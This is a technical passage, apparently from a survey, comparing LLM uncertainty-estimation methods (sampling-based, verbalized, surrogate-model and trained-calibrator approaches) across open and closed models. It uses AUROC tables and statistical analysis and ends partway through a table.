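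The last two rows are the clearest evidence against a single ranking for API models. GPT-5's stated number was much better than its hedging, while Claude Sonnet 4's hedging was excellent and its stated number was no better than chance. Refusals may explain some of Claude's hedging score, since a model told to hedge might decline more of the questions it would have got wrong.

### How well do the rankings agree?

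Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two models put the methods in the same order. It is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give 0 on average.

Wang and Zhang do not report these correlations, which are calculated here from their published AUROCs for the eleven sampling-based methods. On TriviaQA, SelfCheckGPT ranks first on Qwen3-4B and eighth on GPT-5-mini, which adds 7² = 49 to the sum of squared rank differences. Inverse-entropy, which compares the similarities among reworded questions with the similarities among their answers, rises from tenth to second and adds 8² = 64. The sum for all eleven methods is 182, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − (6 × 182)/1,320, or 0.17.

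| Pair of models | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.54 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-4B and GPT-5-mini | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-30B and GPT-5-mini | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini | 0.25 | 0.29 | −0.09 |

The ranking of methods on Qwen3-4B is a poor predictor of their ranking on GPT-5-mini. The closed API may not be the cause, because the ranking also changes between two open models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V3.2. On TriviaQA, DeepSeek-V3.2's ranking is closer to the reverse of Qwen3-4B's than GPT-5-mini's is. Size alone does not reorder the methods either, since DeepSeek-V3.2 is far larger than Qwen3-4B but largely keeps its ranking on HotpotQA and CoQA. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-30B's ranking agrees with GPT-5-mini's about as well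 as with Qwen3-4B's.

Two methods account for most of the disagreement on HotpotQA. Between Qwen3-4B and GPT-5-mini, SPUQ rises from seventh to first and inverse-entropy from last to third. Without them, the correlation between the two models is 0.72 instead of 0.26. Both methods reword the question, and both rank higher on GPT-5-mini than on Qwen3-4B in all three question sets. This fits Taparia and colleagues' earlier finding that paraphrasing exposed errors better than plain repetition in a larger Gemma model on TriviaQA. However, the two methods don't explain the disagreement on TriviaQA or CoQA, where the correlations without them are 0.30 and −0.05.

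Semantic entropy ranks last on GPT-5-mini in all three sets, having ranked sixth, eighth and ninth on Qwen3-4B. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini words the same answer in more varied ways, which could weaken methods that rely on similarity between responses. Ties may also lower semantic entropy's rank. Five answers can be divided into groups by size in only seven ways, so semantic entropy can take only seven values, and it will be zero for most questions if a model's answers usually agree. SelfCheckGPT and the graph measures use the NLI model's probabilities, so they can still give different scores to some of those questions.

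The number of samples could also change the ranking. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, Wang and Zhang found that sampling-based methods generally improved with more samples, while verbalized methods fluctuated. They did not repeat this test on the larger models, so it's unclear whether ten or twenty samples would put the sampling-based methods ahead on GPT-5-mini.

### How much of the reordering is noise?

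GPT-5-mini got 88.4% of the TriviaQA questions right, which leaves only 58 wrong answers out of 500. AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so its precision depends heavily on the smaller group. A formula by Hanley and McNeil gives an approximate standard error for an AUROC of A, with n₁ right answers and n₀ wrong ones:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). With A = 0.74, n₁ = 442 and n₀ = 58, the standard error is 0.030. The formula makes an assumption about how the scores are distributed that does not treat the two groups alike. Swapping their roles gives 0.039.

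Even with the smaller standard error, the range within two standard errors of 0.74 is 0.68 to 0.80. All eleven sampling-based methods fall inside it, with AUROCs on GPT-5-mini from 0.708 to 0.786. The uncertainty is larger on CoQA, where GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time. Only about 25 answers were wrong, so an AUROC of 0.72 has a standard error of 0.044 to 0.059. HotpotQA is the most informative dataset for this model because nearly 200 answers were wrong, which reduces the standard error to about 0.02.

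Those standard errors exaggerate the uncertainty about the order, however, because all eleven methods scored the same answers to the same questions. If the sample happens to include several confident mistakes that hardly any method can detect, every AUROC falls together and the order may not change at all. For the difference between two methods, the standard error is

SE_diff² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂

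where r is the correlation between their sampling errors. Suppose each AUROC has a standard error of 0.030. If the errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 0.042. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be only 0.019.

The value of r depends on the pair of methods. Average dissimilarity and kernel language entropy use the same five answers and the same NLI judgments, so their errors are probably almost perfectly correlated. SPUQ shares less with the other methods because it samples answers to reworded questions. Its lead of 0.077 over semantic entropy on TriviaQA is 1.8 standard errors if r is 0 and about 4 if r is 0.8. This lead is also the largest of 55 possible differences, so luck is more likely to have exaggerated it.

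Wang and Zhang released their benchmark data, so a researcher could use a paired bootstrap to measure how secure the order of the two methods is. The researcher would draw 500 questions at random with replacement, recalculate both methods' AUROCs on that draw, and record the difference. Repeating this a few thousand times would show how much the difference varies.

Noise affects the small model's ranking too. On TriviaQA, the top five sampling-based methods on Qwen3-4B are within 0.005 of one another, and SelfCheckGPT is first by 0.0009. That lead is too small to expect it to hold on a second sample of questions, even for the same model. The correlation of −0.54 with DeepSeek-V3.2 also depends on small differences. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the ten methods other than inverse-entropy span only 0.033, and the model got almost nine in ten TriviaQA questions right.

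The correlations are imprecise because there are only eleven methods. Two unrelated rankings of eleven items would have a correlation between about −0.6 and 0.6 roughly 95% of the time. Several of the methods are also close variants of one another, so the effective number is even smaller. The 0.17 for TriviaQA is compatible with no agreement or with moderate agreement.

Choosing between two methods with similar scores therefore requires more graded answers than these benchmarks provide. With a correlation of 0.8 and GPT-5-mini's accuracy on TriviaQA, a difference of 0.02 would equal two standard errors at about 1,800 questions.

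### What one closed model can show

The benchmark shows that ranking first on Qwen3-4B doesn't guarantee ranking first on GPT-5-mini. The evidence for a systematic change is strongest when comparing stated-confidence methods with sampling-based ones, because whole groups of methods changed places and a second research team found a similar contrast. The evidence on how sampling-based methods rank against each other is weaker, because many of the differences between them are smaller than their likely error.

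Wang and Zhang's comparison cannot show that the methods ranked differently on GPT-5-mini because it is closed. GPT-5-mini also differs from the other three models in its developer, its training and probably its size, and the effects of these differences can't be separated with only one closed model. Every method used only text on every model, including the open ones, so the change in ranking came from differences between the models or their settings, not from differences in access. To draw conclusions about closed models in general, a researcher would need to test several from different developers, alongside open models of similar accuracy.

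The multiple-choice results also show that rankings can transfer well. On TruthfulQA, T3 ranked first on both Qwen3-4B (AUROC 0.855) and GPT-5-mini (0.860). This method has the model write a case for each option before it states its confidence. UF, which combines the spread of the model's answers with a test of how firmly it sticks to an option, came second on both. Across the 16 methods and versions tested on TruthfulQA, the rank correlation between the two models is 0.82, calculated from Wang and Zhang's figures.

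The range of scores helps explain the contrast. On TruthfulQA, the methods ran from 0.551 to 0.855 on Qwen3-4B, so a few points of noise could not move the worst ones to the top. The sampling-based methods scored much closer together on written answers. But a wide range does not guarantee that the ranking transfers. On TriviaQA, the correlation over all 26 methods and versions is only 0.16, mainly because the single-request verbalized methods rise from the bottom four places on Qwen3-4B to third, sixth, eighth and thirteenth on GPT-5-mini.

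The ranking of methods can also change when only the questions change. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 methods on four open models and GPT-4.1, using matched versions of 539 questions. One version of each question had a single correct answer, and another had several. The methods were scored by prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for discarding answers at random and 1 for discarding them in the ideal order.

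Averaged over the five models, stated confidence ranked second on the single-answer questions, with a ratio of 0.611. On questions with several valid answers, it ranked last, at 0.262, and a version of semantic entropy ranked first, at 0.429. Moving from a trivia benchmark to requests such as "name a desert animal" could therefore produce a reordering as large as any in Wang and Zhang's tables, even if the model stays the same.

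### Why hedging comes last here and first elsewhere

Wang and Zhang found that confidence expressed in words did worst of the four verbalized methods. With one request, its average AUROC on written answers was 0.698, against 0.722 for a single stated number and 0.771 for VPD. In Tao and colleagues' study of 80 models, hedging had the best average. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies measured different things.

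In Wang and Zhang's version, a fixed table converts a set of uncertainty expressions into numbers, which gives few distinct values and many ties. The judge in the 80-model study rated the whole response instead, so it could give different scores to two responses that contained the same phrase.

Converting hedges to numbers also adds error. In their paper on human-like uncertainty, Tao and colleagues compared several ways of scoring hedged sentences against people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The mean squared error was 183 when they asked GPT-5 directly and 51 for their small trained model, or typical errors of about 14 and 7 points. Even with the trained model, GPT-5-mini's hedging only tied with its stated number on SimpleQA, and it scored lower on NQ-Open (0.602 versus 0.739) and PopQA (0.665 versus 0.791).

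The 80-model average also includes many weak models whose badly formatted responses made hedging look better than it was. Tao and colleagues found that neither method was consistently better on models closer to those Wang and Zhang used. Hedging scored higher on Qwen3-30B-A3B (0.748 to 0.733), but the stated number scored higher on the DeepSeek chat model (0.757 to 0.718) and GPT-4.1-mini (0.765 to 0.744).

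The 80-model study used only multiple-choice questions, while Wang and Zhang's average covers only written answers. Wang and Zhang's TruthfulQA results are the closest match to the 80-model study, and they partly agree with it. With one request, the hedging method had the highest AUROC of the four verbalized methods on Qwen3-4B (0.786) but the lowest on GPT-5-mini (0.733).

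## Can an open model's uncertainty stand in for a closed model's?

GPT-6 Astra's API returns no token probabilities, but anyone can put the same question to an open model and read that model's probabilities. The closed model (the target) still supplies the answer, while the open model (the surrogate or proxy) supplies the confidence score. The danger is that the score reflects which questions are hard for the surrogate, and these may overlap little with the questions the target gets wrong.

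### Borrowing a probability

Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, proposed using an open model's probabilities to estimate the confidence of closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude-v1.3, which returned no probabilities at the time. They gave each multiple-choice question to both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, kept GPT-4's answer, and used the probability that Llama 2 gave to its own choice as the confidence score.

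The surrogate's confidence score doesn't depend on GPT-4's answer. If Llama 2 answers Canberra with probability 0.9 and GPT-4 answers Sydney, then Sydney gets a confidence of 0.9. The score is a property of the question, like Wang and Zhang's U(x), so two closed models that give opposite answers to a question would get the same score.

The surrogate's probability can also be mixed with the target's stated confidence:

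c = (1 − α) · c_target + α · c_surrogate

Suppose GPT-4 states a confidence of 0.9 for two answers, and Llama 2's probabilities on those questions are 0.95 and 0.40. Giving Llama 2's probabilities a weight of α = 0.4, which worked best for GPT-4, produces mixed scores of 0.92 and 0.70, which breaks the tie.

The table shows GPT-4's averages over 12 multiple-choice datasets. "AUC" is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, as in Tian and colleagues' study.

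| GPT-4 | AUC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 73.5% | 0.500 |
| Stated confidence | 80.5% | 0.650 |
| Llama 2 70B's probability | 82.1% | 0.657 |
| Mixture of the two | 83.4% | 0.699 |
| Stated confidence from five samples | 82.8% | 0.719 |
| Mixture with the five-sample confidence | 84.6% | 0.741 |

Random scores get an AUC of 73.5% because that is GPT-4's accuracy. Even a perfect ranking would fall short of 100%, since raising coverage eventually means accepting wrong answers. For a model with accuracy a, the maximum is a(1 − ln a), or about 96% for GPT-4. Stated confidence closes about a third of the gap between random and perfect ranking, and the best mixture closes about half.

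The surrogate alone had a higher AUC than stated confidence on 9 of the 12 datasets, but their average AUROCs were nearly equal (0.657 and 0.650). The 84.6% comes from adding Llama 2 to stated confidence combined from five GPT-4 samples, rather than to a single GPT-4 response. That combined confidence already had an AUROC of 0.719 without the surrogate.

Much of the benefit comes from breaking ties. GPT-4 stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half the questions and used only eight values, while Llama 2's probabilities took 1,456 different values. With α = 0.001, the surrogate does little more than order answers that have the same stated confidence, yet the AUROC was 0.692, close to the best mixture's 0.699. This version needs no tuning, whereas Shrivastava and colleagues seem to have chosen the best α using the same questions they tested on.

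### Why a weaker model can help, and when it can't

A weaker model can be a useful surrogate for a stronger one if the same questions are hard for both. The surrogate doesn't need to answer a hard question correctly, as long as it spreads its probability over several options. Shrivastava and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B was a better surrogate for GPT-4 than the smaller Llama 2 13B. Its correctness across questions also correlated more strongly with GPT-4's (0.39, compared with 0.19 for the 13B model).

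But the surrogate can't help if the target has learned the material that is hard for the surrogate. Suppose a surrogate is confident on 600 of 1,000 questions. The invented counts below show how many answers two targets get wrong.

| Surrogate's confidence | Questions | Errors by target A | Errors by target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 30 | 24 |
| Low | 400 | 170 | 16 |
| AUROC | | 0.78 | 0.50 |

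The surrogate gives the same scores for both targets, but they are useful only for target A, which makes most of its mistakes where the surrogate's confidence is low. Target B has an error rate of 4% in both the low- and high-confidence groups, so the surrogate's confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers. A user who sent the 400 low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would catch 170 errors by target A. With target B, the reviewer would read 384 correct answers to find 16 errors.

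The 2023 results show some signs of this. The next table shows how well Llama 2 70B's probability ranked the answers of four models, including its own.

| Target | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, Llama 2 70B's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 58.8% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.1% | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Claude-v1.3 | 65.5% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 73.5% | 0.65 | 0.66 |

As the targets became more accurate, the surrogate got worse at ranking their answers, and its lead over stated confidence shrank from 0.20 on GPT-3.5 to 0.01 on GPT-4. Three closed models are too few to establish a trend, but a small open model used this way would probably be a poor surrogate for a target much stronger than GPT-4.

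### Letting the surrogate read the target's answers

A surrogate can also read what the target wrote. Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, sampled several answers from GPT-4o to each of 3,000 questions about images and passed them to a small open model that also accepts images. The small model supplies two things for each answer: an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing the answer's meaning, and the probability p_i that the small model would have given that answer. For k answers, the uncertainty score is

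V = U + (α / k) Σ (1 − p_i), with U = (1 / 2k) ln det(ΦΦᵀ + εI)

Φ is a matrix with one embedding per row, and ε is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. U measures the volume that the embeddings span, so it is larger when the answers differ in meaning. With two answers, U is about −0.07 if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is 0.5 and about −0.98 if it is 0.99. The second term is αQ, where Q is the average improbability of the answers. The constant α, which is unrelated to the mixing weight above, puts the two terms on a similar scale and can be set without graded answers.

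This worked well for GPT-4o. The AUROC was 0.893 with LLaVA-1.5-7B as the surrogate, 0.890 with LLaVA-1.5-13B and 0.839 with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision.

Hayes and colleagues got a very different result with a surrogate of similar size. They drew five answers to each question from Qwen3-VL-8B, computed their semantic entropy, and used it to score the answers of stronger models, including GPT-5.2. On 1,376 text responses, the AUROC was 0.467, slightly worse than chance.

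| | Lau and colleagues | Hayes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Short questions about images | Hard text questions |
| Model that produced the samples | GPT-4o, the target | Qwen3-VL-8B, the surrogate |
| Surrogate's role | Reads the target's answers | Answers the questions itself |
| AUROC | 0.839 to 0.893 | 0.467 |

The most important difference is probably which model produced the samples. In UMPIRE, the variation between answers comes from GPT-4o, and the open model only measures it. A separate experiment by Lau and colleagues supports this explanation. They used LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose internals they could read, as the target and had six other models score the same answers. The table shows the AUROC for each part of the score.

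| Model that reads the answers | U (spread) | Q (improbability) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, the target itself | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.876 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.859 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.861 | 0.836 | 0.863 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.860 | 0.803 | 0.843 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.845 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | 0.863 | 0.759 | 0.840 |
| BakLLaVA-v1 | 0.863 | 0.724 | 0.840 |

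The measured spread of the answers is almost the same for every surrogate, but their improbability depends heavily on which surrogate computes it. For four of the six surrogates, adding improbability to the spread made the ranking worse. Mainly, then, a sampling-based method transferred, with the open model used in place of the NLI model in semantic entropy. The high AUROCs on GPT-4o are therefore weak evidence that an open model's uncertainty can replace a closed model's. Obtaining them also took several requests to GPT-4o per question, which a surrogate might have avoided.

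Using a surrogate instead of the target model as the reader also affected calibration. When scores were rescaled without graded answers, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.026 with the target and as high as 0.206 with a surrogate. Platt scaling on graded answers to a fifth of the questions reduced ECE to between 0.022 and 0.052. Lau and colleagues therefore recommend surrogates mainly for ranking answers.

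The questions must also explain some of the contrast. In the tests described earlier, sampling from the target itself also gave near-chance results on hard text questions, so replacing Qwen3-VL-8B's samples with GPT-5.2's might not have made the method work. Long answers alone don't seem to make it fail, though. A length-adjusted version of UMPIRE had AUROCs of 0.745 and 0.740 on two sets of visual reasoning problems when an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL reasoning model scored its own answers, which averaged 1,740 tokens.

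The capability gap is a third possible cause. Qwen3-VL-8B may fail most of the hardest questions, as Llama-3.1-8B did on BBEH. If it is guessing on a question, its samples will vary whether or not GPT-5.2 can solve it, much as with target B above. This gap matters less when the surrogate only has to read the target's answer rather than answer the question itself. The LLaVA-1.5 models worked better for reading GPT-4o's answers than Llama-3.2-11B-Vision did, even though they are older.

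Hayes and colleagues' result may also contain an error. They computed a second score, the share of the surrogate's five answers that exactly matched the target's response. Its AUROC was 0.466, and its Brier score and ECE matched semantic entropy's to three decimal places. This is strange because only the second score depends on the target's response.

A researcher could separate these explanations by sampling answers from both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-8B, computing the same score from each set, and ranking the same GPT-5.2 responses by each score. Repeating this on easy questions with short answers would show how much the task matters.

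### Training the surrogate to imitate the target

If a surrogate fails because it differs too much from the target, training it to behave more like the target might help. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, did this without using any grades, through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). They collected GPT-4's answers to 100 prompts, kept ten similar answers to each, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to reproduce them. A second network, the discriminator, learned to tell the Llama model's answers from GPT-4's, and the training rewarded the Llama model when the discriminator mistook its answers for GPT-4's.

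The trained surrogate then reads a single answer from GPT-4 and computes a score from its logits, the raw numbers behind its token probabilities. For each token, the score multiplies two kinds of uncertainty. One is high when several tokens look about equally likely, and the other is high when even the best candidates have low logits:

EU = K / Σ (α_k + 1)

Here α_k is the logit of candidate k, with negative values set to zero, and K is the number of candidates. If ten candidates all have a logit of 20, EU is 0.05, and if they all have a logit of 4, it is 0.20. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so a score based on them would be the same too. The final score averages the most uncertain fifth of the tokens.

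For GPT-4, the AUROC was 0.808 on TruthfulQA, 0.699 on BioASQ's biomedical questions and 0.689 on TriviaQA, an average of 0.732. The best sampling-based method averaged 0.620 with ten samples per question. But the imitation training contributed little to the surrogate's performance, at least on TruthfulQA, where Cui and colleagues also tested the surrogate without it.

| TruthfulQA, AUROC | Target's own logits | Untrained surrogate | Trained surrogate |
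|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.722 | 0.780 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.660 | 0.723 | 0.748 |
| GPT-4 | – | 0.778 | 0.808 |

Training added between 0.02 and 0.03, but half of the training prompts came from the same dataset as the test questions, so a user with different questions might gain less. The paper's theoretical guarantee covers only how well a set of samples represents the target's answers to one prompt, and doesn't extend to new prompts. Answers to 100 prompts are also unlikely to give a 3-billion-parameter model much of GPT-4's knowledge.

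Cui and colleagues' untrained surrogate had an AUROC of 0.778 for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, whereas Llama 2 70B, a far larger model, had one below 0.55 in the 2023 study. Llama 2 scored its own choice of answer, while the surrogate scored the words GPT-4 wrote, which may explain the difference. However, the two tests also differ in format, and Cui and colleagues graded TruthfulQA by automatic text similarity to reference answers, so a surrogate could do well by recognising a familiar style of answer. On the other two datasets, where a language model graded the answers, the AUROCs were about 0.1 lower.

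The surrogate didn't always beat the target's own logits either. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B's logits scored 0.752 and the trained surrogate scored 0.694. TriviaQA mostly tests factual recall, so a small model's missing knowledge should lower its score most there.

### Disagreement between models

Other methods ask whether different models give the same answer, which requires only text. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, sample answers from the target and from a group of other models, and measure how similar the answers are in meaning on a scale from 0 to 1:

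AU = 1 − average similarity among the target's own answers

TU = 1 − average similarity between the target's answers and the other models' answers

EU = TU − AU

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is essentially the average dissimilarity measure from Lin, Trivedi and Sun. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is the extra disagreement that appears when other models answer, and total uncertainty (TU) is the sum of the two. If the target always answers Sydney when asked for Australia's capital and the other models always answer Canberra, AU is 0, so sampling the target alone would miss the error, but EU and TU are both 1.

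For five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, TU had a higher average AUROC than AU on all ten sets of tasks. Both scores used ten answers per question, with two from each of five models for TU and all ten from the target model for AU. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on translation from German. Gains were smaller on TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

EU was most useful where the target's own answers agreed. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, wrong answers had clearly higher EU than right ones. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that models rarely share their self-consistent errors. According to Hamidieh and colleagues, an earlier method by Xue and colleagues (2025) used a single verifier model and compared answers across models only when the target's consistency was intermediate. That saves requests, but it doesn't check cases where the target consistently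 gives the same wrong answer.

Disagreement between models doesn't show which one is wrong. If the target always answers Canberra and the other models always answer Sydney, EU and TU are again 1, and the method flags a correct answer. Hamidieh and colleagues found this problem in their own data. They measured how much accuracy would rise if someone could always pick whichever model was right. This gain is large when the models answer different questions correctly. Across datasets, EU's AUROC tended to be lower where the gain was larger (correlation −0.72). EU worked best on questions that all the models tended to get right or wrong together, provided that their wrong answers differed.

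The method should therefore work less well when it compares a strong closed model with weaker ones, because in many disagreements only the closed model will be right. In a test on TriviaQA with Mistral-7B as the target, larger and more capable comparison models helped more. Weighting the models by their accuracy might also help, but the experiments used equal weights because the models had similar ability.

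Hamidieh and colleagues tested two closed models on SimpleQA. Using TU instead of AU raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An AUROC of 0.58 would still leave a user of Claude with little basis for deciding which answers to check.

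## Can a calibrator trained on some models judge the answers of others?

Unlike most surrogates, a calibrator is trained on answers graded for correctness. One training example might be a question about the capital of Australia, the answer "Sydney" and the grade 0. After training, the calibrator can score new answers that haven't been graded.

The test must not reuse training questions, even with answers from a different model. Otherwise the calibrator could memorise that "Canberra" is the right answer to one of them and appear to have learned to detect errors. Hayes and colleagues avoid this by putting every model's answers to a given question in the same set, either training or test.

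If a calibrator works for models it wasn't trained on, someone could train it on answers from an open model that costs little to run and then use it on GPT-6 Astra. Otherwise, the user has to grade a set of answers from every new model.

### Features and logistic regression

The simplest calibrators reduce each question and its answers to a few numerical features. In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) compute eleven such features, ten of which measure agreement between repeated answers. They sample the original question five times. They also ask it after translating it into French and back, reordering some sentences, repeating a sentence, or removing common words such as "the". Each of the five procedures gives two features, the number of distinct meanings among the answers and their average word overlap. The eleventh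 feature measures whether one part of an answer contradicts another.

Logistic regression turns the features x₁ to x₁₁ into a confidence score:

c = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₁x₁₁)))

Pedapati and colleagues fitted the weights w to 1,000 graded answers for each model and dataset. They trained calibrators on answers from three open models (Llama 2 13B, Flan-UL2 and Mistral 7B) and from GPT-4, then applied each calibrator to the other models' answers. The table shows AUROC on GPT-4's answers. The middle column gives the average for the calibrators trained on the open models.

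| Dataset | Stated confidence, no training | Calibrator from an open model | Calibrator from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| SQuAD | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| CoQA | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Natural Questions | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

On average, the calibrators trained on open models improved on stated confidence by about half as much as GPT-4's own calibrator did. They did about as well as a calibrator fitted on 500 of GPT-4's own answers. When GPT-4's calibrator was applied to the open models, the average loss was also about 0.02.

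The calibrators transfer well partly because their exact weights matter little with these features. More agreement should nearly always mean higher confidence, and on each dataset much the same features mattered most for all four models. If a calibrator relied on a single feature, the size of that feature's weight would not affect AUROC, though it could still change how many answers pass a given threshold. Pedapati and colleagues report no ECE for the transferred calibrators, so their results don't show whether a threshold chosen for one model would work for another.

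The test was also narrow. Every transfer stayed within one dataset, and an answer counted as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer passed a threshold. The method takes about 25 requests per question. One of them uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. This isn't possible with current Claude models because their temperature is fixed.

### Calibrators that read the text

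A fine-tuned language model can read the question and answer directly, so it needs only one answer from the target. *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) presents APRICOT, which uses a small text model called DeBERTa. The main version of APRICOT automatically groups similar questions and trains DeBERTa on the target model's accuracy in each group, rather than on the grade of each answer. If GPT-3.5 got three of the four questions in a group about capitals right, all four answers, including the wrong one, would have a training value of 0.75.

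APRICOT's training rewards the calibrator for recognising difficult kinds of question, and the calibrator did respectably even when it saw only the question. When it also saw the answer, its AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.72 on TriviaQA and 0.81 on CoQA. The probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.69 and 0.70, and the model's stated confidence scored no more than 0.63 and 0.54. For the open Vicuna 7B, APRICOT scored 0.83 and 0.82. But Ulmer and colleagues trained a separate calibrator for each target model, so their results show that the method works on a closed model, but not whether a calibrator trained on another model would transfer to it.

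In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested transfer among open models by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B as a calibrator on MMLU answers from eight open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. On two models absent from training, its AUROC was at least as high as that of calibrators trained on those models (0.876 against 0.853 for Phi-3-mini, and 0.877 against 0.876 for Qwen3-32B). The calibrator transferred less well to new questions than to new models. On TriviaQA, it matched the AUROC of a calibrator trained on TriviaQA (0.896 and 0.895), but its ECE was 0.105 against 0.023.

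Transfer between models is less surprising if a model has no special insight into its own answers. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B to judge both their own answers and each other's. Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did, with an AUROC of 0.875 against 0.788. Given only the questions, the two models were almost equally good at predicting which ones Llama would answer correctly (0.753 and 0.747), so Qwen's advantage probably came from knowing more of the correct answers. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found something similar with simple text classifiers, which matched or beat a model's own confidence, sampled 20 times per question, on three of six benchmarks.

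If calibrators depend on knowing the right answer, a small one should struggle to judge a frontier model's answers, because many of the errors will be on questions the calibrator couldn't answer either. It would then have to rely on how hard the question looks and how the answer reads, which both contain some information. When Xiao and colleagues added the chosen option to the question, the share of grades their calibrator predicted correctly rose by 7 percentage points, and including the rest of the response raised it by about 3 more.

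### Pinocchio

Pinocchio, the calibrator built by Hayes and colleagues, is the most relevant test for API users because it includes current closed models. They started from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads text and images, and fine-tuned it with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights. The prompt contains the question, the answer and, where known, the names of the benchmark and the target model. It then asks whether the answer is correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes. The score comes from the logits of those two options:

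P(correct) = exp(z_ii) / (exp(z_i) + exp(z_ii))

If "ii" has a logit of 2 and "i" has a logit of 1, the score is 0.73.

The training set has 32,419 graded answers to questions from 20 benchmarks. The answers come from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Kimi 3 and Qwen3.5-397B, with 3,712 to 4,960 from each. Hayes and colleagues looked for benchmarks on which strong models score between 20% and 80%, because a calibrator learns little from a benchmark on which almost every answer is right. More than half of the answers are to questions about images, on which strong models still make many errors.

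On held-out answers from the seven training models, Pinocchio's AUROC is 0.862, though the figure varies by about 0.01 between tables in the paper. GPT-5-mini, which was not trained for the task, scored only 0.532 on answers from these models. On answers from thirteen models absent from training, Pinocchio averaged 0.814.

| Unseen model | Weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0.863 |
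| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 0.832 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 0.807 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 0.804 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0.783 |
| Mistral-7B | Open | 0.828 |
| Devstral-2-24B | Open | 0.826 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open | 0.825 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Open | 0.825 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | Open | 0.802 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Open | 0.801 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Open | 0.793 |
| Granite-4.1-30B | Open | 0.793 |

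The closed models average 0.818 and the open ones 0.812, so Pinocchio works about equally well on both. Training on related models doesn't seem to matter much either. The training set contains no Google model, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest score, while Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest despite two Claude models in the training set. The score for GPT-6 Astra is based on only 380 answers and has a standard error of at least 0.02, so the model's rank among the closed models is uncertain.

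Leaving the question blank lowered Pinocchio's AUROC from 0.863 to 0.805, so most of the useful information is in the answer. Pinocchio doesn't seem to rely mainly on hedges, since removing them from every answer changed AUROC by less than 0.001. Part of the score also depends on the benchmark names in the prompt, which a real user's questions don't have.

The calibrator's size made almost no difference. A version with 0.8 billion parameters scored 0.861, and the full 8-billion version scored 0.859, although the smaller one was tested only on text. If a calibrator mostly checked answers against its stored knowledge, the smaller version would probably have scored lower, because it should store far less. On these hard questions, both versions may instead be detecting features of the text that tend to accompany errors.

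### From one open model to two closed ones

About three quarters of Pinocchio's training answers come from closed models, so its main results provide little evidence about a calibrator trained only on open ones. Hayes and colleagues tested this directly in an earlier experiment. They trained calibrators on answers from one model at a time and tested them on the other two. The table also gives results for calibrators trained on the two models not being tested, and on all three.

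| Source of training answers | Tested on GPT-5-mini (closed) | Tested on GPT-5.2 (closed) | Tested on Qwen3.5 (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | – | 0.715 | 0.693 |
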